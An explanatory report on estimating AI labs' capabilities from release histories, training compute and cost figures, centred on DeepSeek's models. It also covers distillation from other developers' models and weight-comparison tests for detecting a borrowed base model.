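# Estimating a Hidden AI Lab's Capabilities from Its Development History and Its Use of Other Developers' Models

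## What analysts are trying to estimate

An AI lab is a company or institute that develops AI models, and it does most of its work in private. Governments, competitors and independent researchers therefore estimate its capabilities from the models it has released, the money and chips it used to develop them, and any sign that it built them on other developers' work. The models are mostly large language models, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which read and write text and computer code.

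In July 2026 Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, released Kimi K3, which appeared to be catching up with the best versions of Claude and ChatGPT, according to the Associated Press article *Chinese AI model takes US tech industry by surprise* (O'Brien, 2026). Within a week, a White House official, Michael Kratsios, claimed that Moonshot had developed K3 with the help of outputs from Fable, a model of the American company Anthropic (SiliconANGLE, *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI*, 2026). The question for analysts is whether Moonshot could have built K3 alone.

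Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the American lead might have collapsed with the release of K3, or that K3 might itself reflect the power of American technology. Both can be true because they concern different quantities.

### Present capability, independent capability and the rate of improvement

Present capability is what a lab's current best model can do, whoever made its parts, and today's risk of misuse depends on it. In June 2026 GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, drew attention for matching Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at agentic work, meaning long tasks that a model carries out by itself with software tools. According to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), leaders of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance were warning at the same time that AI models only months away would dramatically accelerate cyber threats. GLM-5.2 is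 an open-weight model, so anyone can download its trained parameters, run them and modify them. Someone who uses it to break into a computer network gets the same help whether Z.ai developed the model entirely by itself or relied partly on other developers' work.

Analysts can answer most questions about present capability by testing, if they have something to test. On K3's launch day they had less to test than the headlines suggested, because Moonshot planned to publish the weights eleven days later. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) also cautioned that early benchmarks might overstate how reliably the model did real work.

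Independent capability is what the lab could build without access to other developers' weights or outputs. Anyone who wants to cut off that access needs to know it, and opinions differ widely on how much Chinese labs would lose. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, holds that training on the outputs of leading models helps these labs but is far from the main driver of their progress, and that losing it would not hamper them much. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts a temporary setback, worst for the independent start-ups, since the big technology companies have rich data of their own. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* gives a more pessimistic outlook for the Chinese labs, whose gap to the best Western models could grow from the current three to six months to as much as nine months.

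That nine-month figure is weak evidence on the point because it combines tighter controls on chips with tighter controls on outputs. The success of a blocking measure is also weak evidence. Hindustan Times' *Chinese AI giants DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* reports that Anthropic announced new safeguards had cut the data gathered through suspected copying by around 90% to 99%. If accurate, that figure measures how much data the copiers lost, but to estimate independent capability, analysts need to know how much worse the copiers' next models will be.

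Analysts also try to estimate how fast the lab will improve. Forecasts of who will lead in two years depend on this rate, as do some large decisions. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer.

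A lab that is quickly catching up with the leaders can be hard to tell from one that will overtake them. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* considers whether labs with little computing power might keep up by finding innovations faster than their richer rivals or by replicating those rivals' innovations. It doubts that the first approach would work, partly because the labs with the most computing power have produced many of the most notable advances and pay far better. If that is right, a lab that replicates innovations may improve very quickly for years, at a pace largely set by the leaders, but is never likely to overtake them.

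### How a language model is made

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, determine those probabilities. The model learns most of what it knows in pretraining, when the developer runs a very large body of data through the network and adjusts the weights to reduce −log p(next token | preceding tokens) at each position. This value is lower when the model gave more probability to the token that actually came next. The result is a base model, which has learned a great deal but follows instructions poorly. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) reports that the start-up, founded by the former OpenAI executive Mira Murati, pretrained its first model on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video.

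Post-training is all the training after that. It often begins with fine-tuning, in which the developer trains the weights further on new data, typically a much smaller set of requests paired with good answers. If another model wrote the answers, the procedure is called distillation. The model that wrote the answers is the teacher, and the model that learns from them is the student.

"Distillation" once had a narrower meaning. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* traces that meaning to a 2015 paper by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, in which a student model learns to match the teacher model's whole probability distribution. If the teacher gives "cat" a 70% chance of being the next word and "dog" 25%, the student learns both numbers. A lab that buys answers through an API, the paid online channel to a closed model, receives only the word "cat", so it can train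 on a lot of this text but can't distil in the older sense.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards needs no model answers. The developer sets tasks that a computer can check automatically, such as writing a program that has to pass certain tests. The model makes many attempts, the successful ones earn a reward, and training makes the model more likely to repeat the choices that led to them. This takes a lot of computing power. Reflection AI, an American start-up, spent four weeks on reinforcement learning for its model Beam. Help Net Security's *Reflection's Beam trails top open models on coding tests* (2026) reports that the run used about 10,500 Nvidia chips and included more than 100 million attempts.

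In reinforcement learning, the attempts a model learns from have to come from the model itself. Interconnects rightly emphasizes this, because generating those attempts takes most of the computing. A teacher model can prepare a student for this stage, but the lab still has to own or rent the chips and know how to run them.

### Four degrees of dependence

The lightest form of borrowing is to reuse a published architecture, the design of the network before any training. Inkling largely follows the design of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, according to Mynavi News' *元OpenAI CTO率いるThinking Machines、初のモデル公開 性能競争よりカスタマイズ重視* (2026). Both are mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small sub-networks and only a few of them process any given token. Each layer in Inkling has 256 experts plus two shared ones, and six are active at a time. A lab that copies a design like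 this saves some research, but it still has to collect the data, pay for the pretraining, keep thousands of chips running and do all the post-training. No one can later cut off the lab's access to the design, because it is already public.

Training on another model's outputs is a greater form of dependence, and Inkling did this too. Its post-training began with fine-tuning on text from other open-weight models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Raschka notes that most of the post-training compute then went into reinforcement learning, with more than 30 million attempts. So Thinking Machines did its own pretraining and the most compute-intensive part of its post-training, but used other developers' models to produce some of the fine-tuning examples. It expects its next model to use fully self-contained post-training data, according to The Indian Express' *What is Thinking Machines' first AI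 model 'Inkling'*. Until that model exists, outsiders can't tell how much those examples contributed to Inkling's capabilities.

Even training on another model's outputs takes some skill. Interconnects reports many cases in which a particular teacher's outputs unexpectedly made the student worse, and describes the process as a research problem. A model can also inherit capabilities indirectly, through a chain of other models. Anthropic has accused Moonshot of training on Claude's outputs. If that training shaped Kimi K2.5, it also shaped Inkling through Kimi K2.5, whether or not Thinking Machines knew about it.

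Much of the public argument is about whether a model's owner has consented to distillation. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) quotes Kratsios, who accepts distillation as a way to make smaller, more efficient models but condemns it when it is covert and on an industrial scale. The distinction hardly matters for estimating a lab's skill, because an example taken from another developer's model saves the same work with or without the owner's consent. It matters more for forecasting, since an owner who objects may find a way to stop the lab from getting more examples.

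A lab that fine-tunes another developer's weights skips pretraining. It still has to choose the tasks, gather specialist data, decide what counts as a good result and run the post-training. Harvey, a company that sells AI tools to law firms, openly built its model Tenet on Kimi K3. In early results reported in ifanr's *OpenAI亲儿子反水，认中国模型做「赛博义父」* (2026), Tenet completed nearly twice as many tasks as K3 on a legal test. Harvey wrote that test itself, for the work it trained Tenet to do, so the gain may be smaller elsewhere. If the gain holds up, it would show that Harvey is good at post-training for legal work, but not whether Harvey could pretrain a model like K3. Huxiu's *中国模型，全球底座* (2026) lists many more models built on Chinese base models, including AI 3.0 from the Japanese company Rakuten and Composer 2 from the coding-software company Cursor.

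In the extreme case, relabelling, a lab publishes another developer's weights under a new name, with little or no training of its own. The lab still has to package and host the model, but the model's quality is no evidence that the lab can train one.

In practice the line between relabelling and fine-tuning is blurry, and a company's publicity is a poor guide to it. On 2 September 2026 HUMAIN, an AI company set up by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, released HUMAIN M3 as a "100% Saudi Model". Commenters doubted the claim. The model had 428 billion parameters, with 23 billion active at a time, the same as MiniMax M3 from China, and the man who had announced it soon confirmed that HUMAIN had started from MiniMax's model. Huxiu reported that HUMAIN had done post-training on its own data, which would make the model a fine-tune rather than a relabelled copy.

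HUMAIN had also trained a smaller model, the 34-billion-parameter ALLaM, from scratch only a year earlier, with a team of more than 120 AI specialists. So using another developer's base model doesn't prove that a lab can't pretrain its own. HUMAIN may have found MiniMax's base better or cheaper than one it could make in the time.

### The basic inference and its premise

Most outside estimates of a lab, however elaborate, come down to the same few steps:

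1. Look at the lab's past releases: how well each performed, and how long after a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) the lab matched it. That delay is the capability lag.
2. Compare this record with the chips, money and researchers that the lab had. A lab that did well with little must be skilled.
3. Estimate what resources it has now.
4. Assume that the skill carries over, and predict the next model from skill and resources together.

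*Measuring the US-China AI Gap* (2025), by the security firm Recorded Future, applies this reasoning to whole countries. It compared funding, regulation, talent, computing power, the spread of AI and the performance of existing models. It put Chinese models about three to six months behind American ones and concluded that China was unlikely to overtake the United States for any sustained period by 2030.

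Step 2 relies on the premise that the lab's output came from its own skill and resources. Otherwise, the comparison doesn't measure skill. Suppose a model of a certain quality normally takes 100 units of computing, and a lab produces one with 10. An analyst who accepts the premise concludes that the lab is ten times as efficient as its rivals and would far outperform them if it used 100 units. But if the lab started from a base model on which another developer had spent 90 units, its efficiency is ordinary and the forecast has no basis.

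This mistake doesn't affect the estimate of present capability, because the model is equally capable however the lab built it. But it makes the estimate of independent capability too high. Its effect on the forecast depends on whether the lab can keep using other developers' models. If it can, a simple extrapolation of its capability lag may turn out correct for the wrong reason, and keep looking correct until the lab loses access to those models.

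A lab that borrows from another developer's models does not necessarily stay behind that developer. Interconnects recalls that Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was for a time ahead of the larger Opus, largely because Anthropic had distilled Opus into it so well, but thinks it unlikely that Chinese labs will pass the American frontier this way. Recorded Future advised Western companies to protect themselves against distillation, so its analysts evidently knew that some of the performance they were measuring might be borrowed.

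Steps 3 and 4 can also fail because people mistake resources for useful capabilities, which Qian thinks is common in American discussions of China. An analyst who only has evidence about resources is especially likely to make this mistake.

### Hidden labs and the evidence about them

A hidden lab is a developer whose best model outsiders cannot test. Some are start-ups that have released nothing, and the usual example is Safe Superintelligence. Reflection AI was in much the same position until October 2026, when it announced Beam, its first open-weight model. Before then, outsiders could point to its founders from DeepMind, its backing from Nvidia and its deal for computing capacity with SpaceX, but not to any test scores. CNA's *Nvidia-backed Reflection unveils first AI model to take on Chinese open models* mentions the founders, the backing and the deal.

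Established companies can also be partly hidden labs. Interconnects says the leading developers use internal-only models to generate training data, so a company's best public product may be less capable than its best internal model.

The remaining kind is a secret state programme, where the lab's existence may itself be in doubt. Recorded Future compares current perceptions of Chinese AI to the "missile gap" of the Cold War, when American leaders had inaccurate data on Soviet missiles for years, until satellite photographs gave them reliable figures in 1961.

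Occasionally outsiders have the opposite problem, where they can see a model but don't know which lab built it. Ox Alpha, a strong model, appeared anonymously on a public platform, and some developers linked it to Z.ai from its technical behaviour and the way it split text into tokens. Z.ai then confirmed they were right, according to NDTV Profit's *Mystery Solved*.

Analysts draw the basic inference from release histories, computing power and spending. To check its premise, they use provenance tests, which compare two models' weights to see whether one derives from the other, and search a model's output for traces of a teacher model. Controlled experiments measure how much fine-tuning and distillation add to a model. Held-out tests, whose tasks were never public, help show whether a high score reflects more than practice on familiar questions. Where a lab has published nothing, analysts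 can use its hiring, funding and hardware, along with the record of earlier attempts to estimate secret weapons programmes that relied on foreign technology.

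## Release histories, computing power and cost

DeepSeek, a Chinese start-up, is a good lab to try the basic inference on because it publishes the weights of its main models along with long technical reports. Its website lists sixteen models and model updates from between September 2024 and October 2026 (DeepSeek, 2026). For each one, an analyst can ask what changed and whether DeepSeek could have got the change from someone else.

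### DeepSeek from V2 to V4.1

DeepSeek's V2 model, from 2024, established two designs that the company carried into its next model. The first, multi-head latent attention, saves memory. A language model uses a mechanism called attention to draw on earlier tokens, and to avoid repeating work it stores a set of numbers for each one in the KV cache. In a long conversation, this cache fills much of a chip's memory. Multi-head latent attention compresses each token's numbers into a short vector and stores little else, which shrinks the cache by up to 93.3%, according to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025). The second design, DeepSeekMoE, is a mixture-of-experts layer with smaller and more numerous experts than usual, plus shared experts that process every token.

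V3 followed in December 2024. It has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes several additions, including a way to spread work more evenly across the model's experts. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router picks the experts for each token. If it picks a few of them too often, the others learn little and their chips sit idle. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven use to the training loss, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead gave each expert a bias, a number that the router adds to the expert's score when choosing. After every training step, the system slightly lowers the bias of overloaded experts and raises that of underloaded ones. The bias affects which experts the router picks, but not how much their output counts.

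DeepSeek took a bigger risk with V3's arithmetic. It did most of the multiplication with 8-bit numbers, which in theory is twice as fast as the usual 16-bit method but less precise. It first tried this on two smaller models for about a trillion tokens, and the loss stayed within 0.25% of the 16-bit version. It also found that Nvidia's H800 chips kept only about 14 bits of precision when adding up 8-bit products, which caused errors of nearly 2% in one test. So it moved the running totals to more precise circuits every 128 elements. Developers discover limitations like this by training large models on H800s, and a lab that only fine-tuned another developer's weights would have had much less reason to look for them.

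R1, the model that made DeepSeek famous in January 2025, has the same architecture as V3 but different post-training. DeepSeek made it by running large-scale reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards on V3's base model. V3 came out about a month before R1, but its post-training had already used reasoning examples from an R1-series model. So while outsiders were judging DeepSeek by V3, the company had an in-house reasoning model whose outputs were good enough to train V3, and outsiders had seen only an early version, R1-Lite.

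DeepSeek made six more model releases in 2025, but counting them overstates how much the models changed. The last, V3.2, had the same number of parameters as V3 (671 billion, with 37 billion active). The main change in design was DeepSeek Sparse Attention, in which each token attends to a selected subset of the earlier tokens instead of all of them.

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 in April 2026, sixteen months after V3. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two sizes: V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters and 49 billion active, and V4-Flash, with 284 billion and 13 billion active. DeepSeek pretrained them on 33 and 32 trillion tokens respectively, more than twice as many as it used for V3. It kept DeepSeekMoE and replaced the attention mechanism. V4 merges the cache entries of neighbouring tokens, four to one in some layers and 128 to one in others, and uses the sparse selection from V3.2 in the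 four-to-one layers. With a million tokens of context, V4-Pro needs a tenth of the cache that V3.2 would.

V4 also changed how layers pass on information. In an ordinary network, each layer adds its output to a single running signal. An existing technique, hyper-connections, keeps several signals side by side (V4 has four) and mixes them at each layer using a matrix B. DeepSeek found that training often became numerically unstable when it stacked many of these layers. It fixed this by forcing B's entries to be non-negative, with every row and every column summing to 1. Such a matrix can't amplify the signal, and multiplying any number of them together gives another matrix of the same kind, so the mixing stays stable however deep the network is.

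Even so, V4's loss kept spiking during training, and going back to an earlier checkpoint only delayed the next spike. DeepSeek traced the spikes to extreme values in the mixture-of-experts layers, which the router seemed to make worse. It found two fixes, which were to cap the extreme values and to use a slightly older copy of the weights to choose the experts for a while whenever a spike occurred. DeepSeek says it doesn't fully understand why these work. This account is decent evidence that DeepSeek did the pretraining itself, since a lab that had started from finished weights would have had to make it up.

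V4's post-training bears more directly on borrowing. DeepSeek trained more than ten specialist models, for fields such as mathematics and coding, each with fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. It then combined them into one model by distillation. The student writes its own answers, and training minimises

Σᵢ wᵢ · D_KL(student ‖ specialistᵢ)

where D_KL measures how far the student's probabilities are from a specialist's, and wᵢ is the importance given to specialist i. DeepSeek calculated this over the full vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. That requires the teacher's whole probability distribution, which an API customer doesn't get, so the teachers must have been models whose weights DeepSeek had. Other developers' outputs could still have entered one step earlier, in the examples for fine-tuning the specialists.

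DeepSeek tested an important piece of V4's code on both Nvidia chips and Huawei's Ascend chips, and reports that the code ran ordinary workloads 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as a strong alternative. So DeepSeek can write efficient software for Huawei's chips, but the test is not evidence that it pretrained V4 on them.

V4.1-Flash came less than five months after the V4 preview, and it also has a new design. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), it has 20 lower layers and 20 upper ones, and most of the prompt skips most of the computation in the upper layers. The main network has 552 billion parameters, nearly twice as many as V4-Flash, and DeepSeek included images from the start of pretraining. This looks like a new pretraining run rather than V4 with more post-training. However, *Context Compaction for World Models* (2026) describes the architecture as a descendant of earlier "decoder-decoder"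 models, which were public.

DeepSeek (2026) credited new pretraining methods and more reinforcement learning for V4.1-Flash's better results than V4-Pro's. Franzen (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts*, was more cautious, because early outside evidence favoured the model on price for performance but showed no clear lead in intelligence. *DeepSeek unveils faster, cheaper AI model, with improved performance*, an article in Global Times, a Chinese state media outlet, reports that DeepSeek attributed the improvement in an October update to reinforcement learning based on self-feedback. It also gives DeepSeek's own figures for a software test, on which the updated model scored 77.0 and Claude Opus 5 scored 74.0.

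### What a series of releases is worth

One strong model is weak evidence of a lab's skill, because it may have come from a lucky training run, a good teacher model or another developer's base model. A long series of strong models makes these explanations less likely, at least if the releases are independent of each other.

Suppose, for illustration, that a skilled lab has a 60% chance of making its next release a strong one, and that an unskilled lab with access to other developers' models has a 30% chance. One strong release then doubles the odds that the lab is skilled, and five independent ones multiply the odds by 2⁵, or 32. But if the same teacher model supplied the data for all five, they amount to little more than one observation, and the factor falls towards 2.

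This is why the documentation matters as much as the number of releases. DeepSeek's reports describe different changes at each step, including 8-bit arithmetic, reinforcement learning for R1 and a new attention mechanism in V4. Most of these changes could have failed separately, and distillation from one teacher model can't explain them all. A new architecture is also evidence against a borrowed base model, because a lab can't easily start from another developer's weights if nobody has published a model with that architecture.

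Counting releases is less informative. DeepSeek's sixteen entries since September 2024 seem to come from only a handful of pretraining runs, with updates, previews and official launches making up the rest. Model names can also mislead. Reuters' *DeepSeek releases official V4 Pro model as it steps up expansion* (2026) notes that V4-Flash had outperformed the April preview of V4-Pro in several independent tests, although Pro is supposed to be the better model and has nearly four times as many active parameters. Reuters took this as a sign of rapid improvement since April. If so, most of the gain probably came from post-training, and an analyst who ranked DeepSeek's models by size would have missed it.

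For Kimi K2, released in July 2025, Moonshot reused the design that DeepSeek had published for V3, including latent attention, but it reports pretraining its own weights on 15.5 trillion tokens. It also changed some of the dimensions, with 384 experts in a layer instead of 256, so V3's weights wouldn't have fitted without modification. By reusing the design, Moonshot could skip many of the experiments behind V2 and V3, and it knew in advance that the design worked at this scale. K2 is therefore good evidence that Moonshot can run a large pretraining job, but weaker evidence that it could have invented the architecture.

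Moonshot's models have since grown much larger than any DeepSeek has published. Clark, in *Import AI 465*, puts Kimi K3 at 2.8 trillion parameters, against 1.6 trillion for DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Moonshot did not get a model of that size by relabelling one of DeepSeek's, whether or not the allegations that it used restricted chips and American models' outputs are true. DeepSeek has borrowed from Moonshot too. For V4, it switched to Muon, an optimizer (the procedure that turns a model's errors into changes to its weights), partly following a recipe that Moonshot's researchers had published.

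When Moonshot or Thinking Machines builds a good model on DeepSeek's design, it also gives an analyst independent confirmation that the design works. Anyone who downloads the weights can count the parameters and measure how fast the model runs. But outsiders can't tell from the weights how many tokens DeepSeek trained on, how many chips it used, or how many attempts failed first, so they have to rely on what DeepSeek reports.

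They also have only the results that DeepSeek chose to publish. Labs rarely write up the runs they abandon. During the sixteen months between V3 and V4, DeepSeek may have worked steadily on one model or given up on two others, and the release list would look the same. An analyst who sees only successes will overestimate how reliably the lab succeeds, and so how good its next model will be. Labs also choose which benchmarks to report. DeepSeek estimated that V4-Pro was three to six months behind the frontier, whereas CAISI (2026), a testing centre in the US government, estimated about eight months.

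Selective reporting affects the benchmark scores most. It affects the account of V4's unstable training least, because a lab that wanted only to impress people would have left that out. The descriptions of methods fall in between, because other labs can try the methods, but nobody outside the lab can tell how much each one contributed to the result.

### Estimating the compute

Analysts can check part of a lab's account with arithmetic. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, counted in FLOP, and for pretraining there is a simple approximation:

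FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per active parameter for each training token. As a token passes through the network, each active parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. Working backwards to find how each parameter should change takes about twice as much arithmetic, which adds another four operations. Inactive experts do not process the token, so the formula uses V3's 37 billion active parameters rather than the full 671 billion. The formula leaves out the comparisons that attention makes between tokens, which add little computation when the training passages are short.

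For V3 the formula gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* puts pretraining at 2.664 million GPU-hours on H800s. A GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour, so this is about 9.6 billion chip-seconds. Dividing the FLOP by the chip-seconds gives 343 trillion operations per second per chip.

An H800 can do at most about 990 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers and about twice that with 8-bit numbers, so the chips ran at about 35% of their 16-bit peak, or 17% of their 8-bit peak. V3's training used a mixture of the two. Large training runs often reach 30 to 45% of the 16-bit peak, so DeepSeek's figures are plausible and not unusually high. The report's other numbers are also consistent. DeepSeek gives 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, or 2.664 million GPU-hours for 14.8 trillion tokens. That would take its cluster of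 2,048 chips 54 days, and DeepSeek reports that pretraining took less than two months.

This shows that the account is consistent, but not that it is true, because DeepSeek supplied nearly all the inputs. An analyst can still use the same arithmetic to detect a false claim. Suppose a start-up claimed to have pretrained a model of V3's size on the same number of tokens in 200,000 H800-hours. Each chip would have had to perform about 4,600 trillion operations per second, more than twice its 8-bit peak. The start-up must have trained on far fewer tokens, used more chip-hours than it admitted, or started from another developer's weights.

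The table applies the formula to the models whose active parameters and training tokens their developers have reported.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated pretraining compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
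| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

V4-Flash used about three-quarters as much pretraining compute as V3, yet its base model beat that of V3.2, V3's improved successor, on most of DeepSeek's internal tests. On MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, it scored 68.3 against 65.5. It did worse on some others, including the mathematics test MATH, where it scored 57.4 against 60.5. Someone making the basic inference would credit this overall gain in efficiency to the lab's skill. *DeepSeek-V4* attributes it to a better architecture, better data and better training methods. Outsiders can study the architecture but can't see the data, so they can't tell how much of the gain came from each of these two.

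V4-Pro needed about three times as much compute as V3. At V3's speed, that would take 7.9 million H800-hours, or more than five months on V3's cluster, so DeepSeek probably had more chips or faster ones by then. An estimate like this helps with step 3 of the basic inference, where the analyst guesses what resources the lab has now.

The formula is becoming less informative as labs change how they train. V4.1-Flash uses 8 billion active parameters to read a prompt and 16 billion to write, so an analyst who picks the wrong figure is off by a factor of two. More seriously, the formula covers only pretraining. This omits little for V3, since DeepSeek reported only 5,000 GPU-hours of post-training. It omits far more for Reflection AI's model, whose four weeks of reinforcement learning on about 10,500 chips come to roughly 7 million chip-hours, about two and a half times DeepSeek's total for V3.

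### The $5.6 million

The best-known number about DeepSeek is the cost of V3, $5.576 million. It comes from multiplying GPU-hours by an assumed rent of $2 an hour:

| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

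The figure covers only the official training run. Right after giving the total, the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* says the figure excludes earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. The calculation counts only rented chip time, so it also leaves out salaries and the cost of collecting the data. It seems to leave out the cost of developing the R1-series model used to train V3 to reason, which would make the $10,000 for post-training less remarkable.

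The omitted costs are large. Epoch AI finds that AI labs spend most of their compute budgets on experiments. If that was true of DeepSeek, the compute behind V3 would have cost at least $11 million at the same rental rate, excluding salaries. Epoch AI also considers many of the claims about R1's low cost overstated.

The main rival estimate is much higher. In January 2025 the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion, with another $944 million to operate them. It based this estimate on its belief that DeepSeek and its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had access to about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, a generation that includes the H800. The estimate depends on that chip count, which outsiders can't check.

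The figures of $5.6 million and $1.6 billion conflict less than the public argument suggested, and could both be right. The first is the rent for 2,048 chips over about two months. The second is the price of a stock of equipment that DeepSeek can use for years to run experiments, train later models and serve customers. It is therefore a mistake to compare DeepSeek's rent for one run with an American company's whole budget and conclude that DeepSeek is hundreds of times as efficient.

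GPU-hours are the best measure of how well DeepSeek runs a training job, because they don't depend on guesses about rent or chip prices. To judge what a lab could do independently, an analyst should use something closer to the larger figure, because a lab that had to work everything out for itself would need to pay for the failed experiments as well as the final run.

DeepSeek's recent finances are consistent with the larger figure. Reuters reports that the company had long avoided outside money but raised about $7.4 billion in June 2026, and that it was planning to at least double its staff and develop its own chip. The amount raised doesn't show how much DeepSeek has already spent, since the money may be for future plans. Still, it seems unlikely that a lab would need this much if it could make leading models for a few million dollars each.

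### How labs with little compute keep up

Even with generous estimates of their spending, many Chinese labs have far less computing power than their American rivals. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI, the company also known as Z.ai, put together. Epoch AI considers three ways for a lab in this position to keep up:

1. It can find better algorithms and improve its data faster than the rich labs do.
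2. It can replicate the rich labs' innovations.
3. It can use the rich labs' models, mainly by training on their outputs.

Each has to help poor labs much more than rich ones. If a new algorithm halves the cost of training for everybody, a lab with a tenth of a richer lab's compute is still at the same relative disadvantage.

There is a case for the first approach. A shortage of chips pushes a lab to try risky ideas for saving compute, and a failed idea wastes less compute in a small training run than in a huge one. DeepSeek's latent attention is the sort of result this can produce. But testing whether an idea works at scale takes compute, and some inventions save more in larger training runs. One example is the Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all language models. DeepSeek also publishes its best ideas, which makes its skill easier for outsiders to see but lets richer labs adopt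 the ideas too, so its advantage is harder to keep.

Replication can be fast. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several labs had their own within months. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, only a little more than pretraining V3, and guesses that o1 took about 4 × 10²⁵. Part of this tenfold difference is surely the advantage of going second, since OpenAI had already shown that reasoning models were worth building, so the basic inference would overstate DeepSeek's efficiency relative to OpenAI's. The figure for o1 is also speculative, because Epoch assumed that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and used relatively little compute for post-training.

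Epoch AI doubts that copying can make up for a tenfold gap. Rich labs can copy poor ones just as easily, especially when the poor ones publish their weights. A lab that instantly understood a rival's new method would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it, while the rival continued to advance. MiniMax and Zhipu AI also use much more compute for experiments than for their final training runs, so they evidently still need to do research despite copying.

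Training on a rich lab's outputs comes closest to meeting the condition, because it can help a weaker lab a lot, while a frontier lab has little to gain from a weaker model's answers. Epoch AI offers what it calls a weak guess that this training makes a lab's compute go several times further but doesn't make up for a tenfold gap. If that's right, a poor lab that matches the frontier has probably done more than train on other models' outputs. But an estimate of the lab's skill that ignores this training could still be off by several times, which is enough to make it useless.

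Training compute figures can't settle whether a model learned from a teacher model. Training on a token takes the same amount of computation whoever wrote it, so 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and 14.8 trillion tokens that include many of another model's answers give the same estimate in FLOP. Fine-tuning on a teacher's answers can also take very little computation. All of V3's post-training, including what it learned from R1, took less than 0.2% of the GPU-hours. DeepSeek disclosed that the teacher was its own model, but the GPU-hours would have looked the same if it had secretly used another company's.

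## Finding a borrowed base model

It is much easier to tell that a lab started from another developer's weights than to tell who wrote its training data, which can't be determined from compute figures. Fine-tuning usually changes a model's billions of weights only slightly, so the new model still closely resembles the original.

An analyst who can reach two models only through an API can compare only the text they write. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that someone who can run both models can also compare their activations, the numbers that pass between their layers, and that someone with both sets of weights can compare the weights directly.

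Developers often don't say where a model came from. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, held 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026. It lets developers name the model they started from but doesn't require them to, and it doesn't check the names they give. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites a survey in which more than 60% of the site's models had no documented parent model.

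### Comparing the weights

The simplest comparison takes the same block of weights from each model, writes it out as a long list of numbers, and calculates the cosine similarity of the two lists:

cos(a, b) = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² · √Σbᵢ²)

Identical lists score 1 and unrelated ones score close to 0. When Bin Adil and Aamir compared a compressed copy of the open-weight model Mistral-7B with the original, the score was 0.998. The copy scored 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape. A light fine-tune of Meta's Llama 2 scored 0.9998 against its base, so in this case fine-tuning changed the weights less than compression did.

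Unrelated models score near zero because developers start pretraining from random weights. The cosine between two lists of n random numbers centred on zero typically has a magnitude of about 1/√n. Bin Adil and Aamir sample half a million numbers from each kind of weight matrix, which gives a typical magnitude of about 0.001.

Training on similar data makes two networks behave alike, but it doesn't line up their weights. A developer could shuffle the units within a hidden layer, along with their connections, without changing any output. Two models might both develop a unit that responds to French text, but it could be unit 12 in one and unit 4,071 in the other, depending on the random starting weights.

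Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, built a statistical test on this:

1. Take the same layer from both models and pair each hidden unit in one with a similar unit in the other, using every unit once.
2. Check whether the pairs are in order, with unit 1 matched to unit 1, unit 2 to unit 2, and so on.
3. Calculate the probability of so orderly a pairing if the two models had started from separate random weights, and combine the results from all the layers.

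Unit 500 in a fine-tuned model is still recognisably the base model's unit 500, whereas pairing up the units of two independent models does no better than a random shuffle. The probability in step 3 is called a p-value, and a very small one is strong evidence that the models are related.

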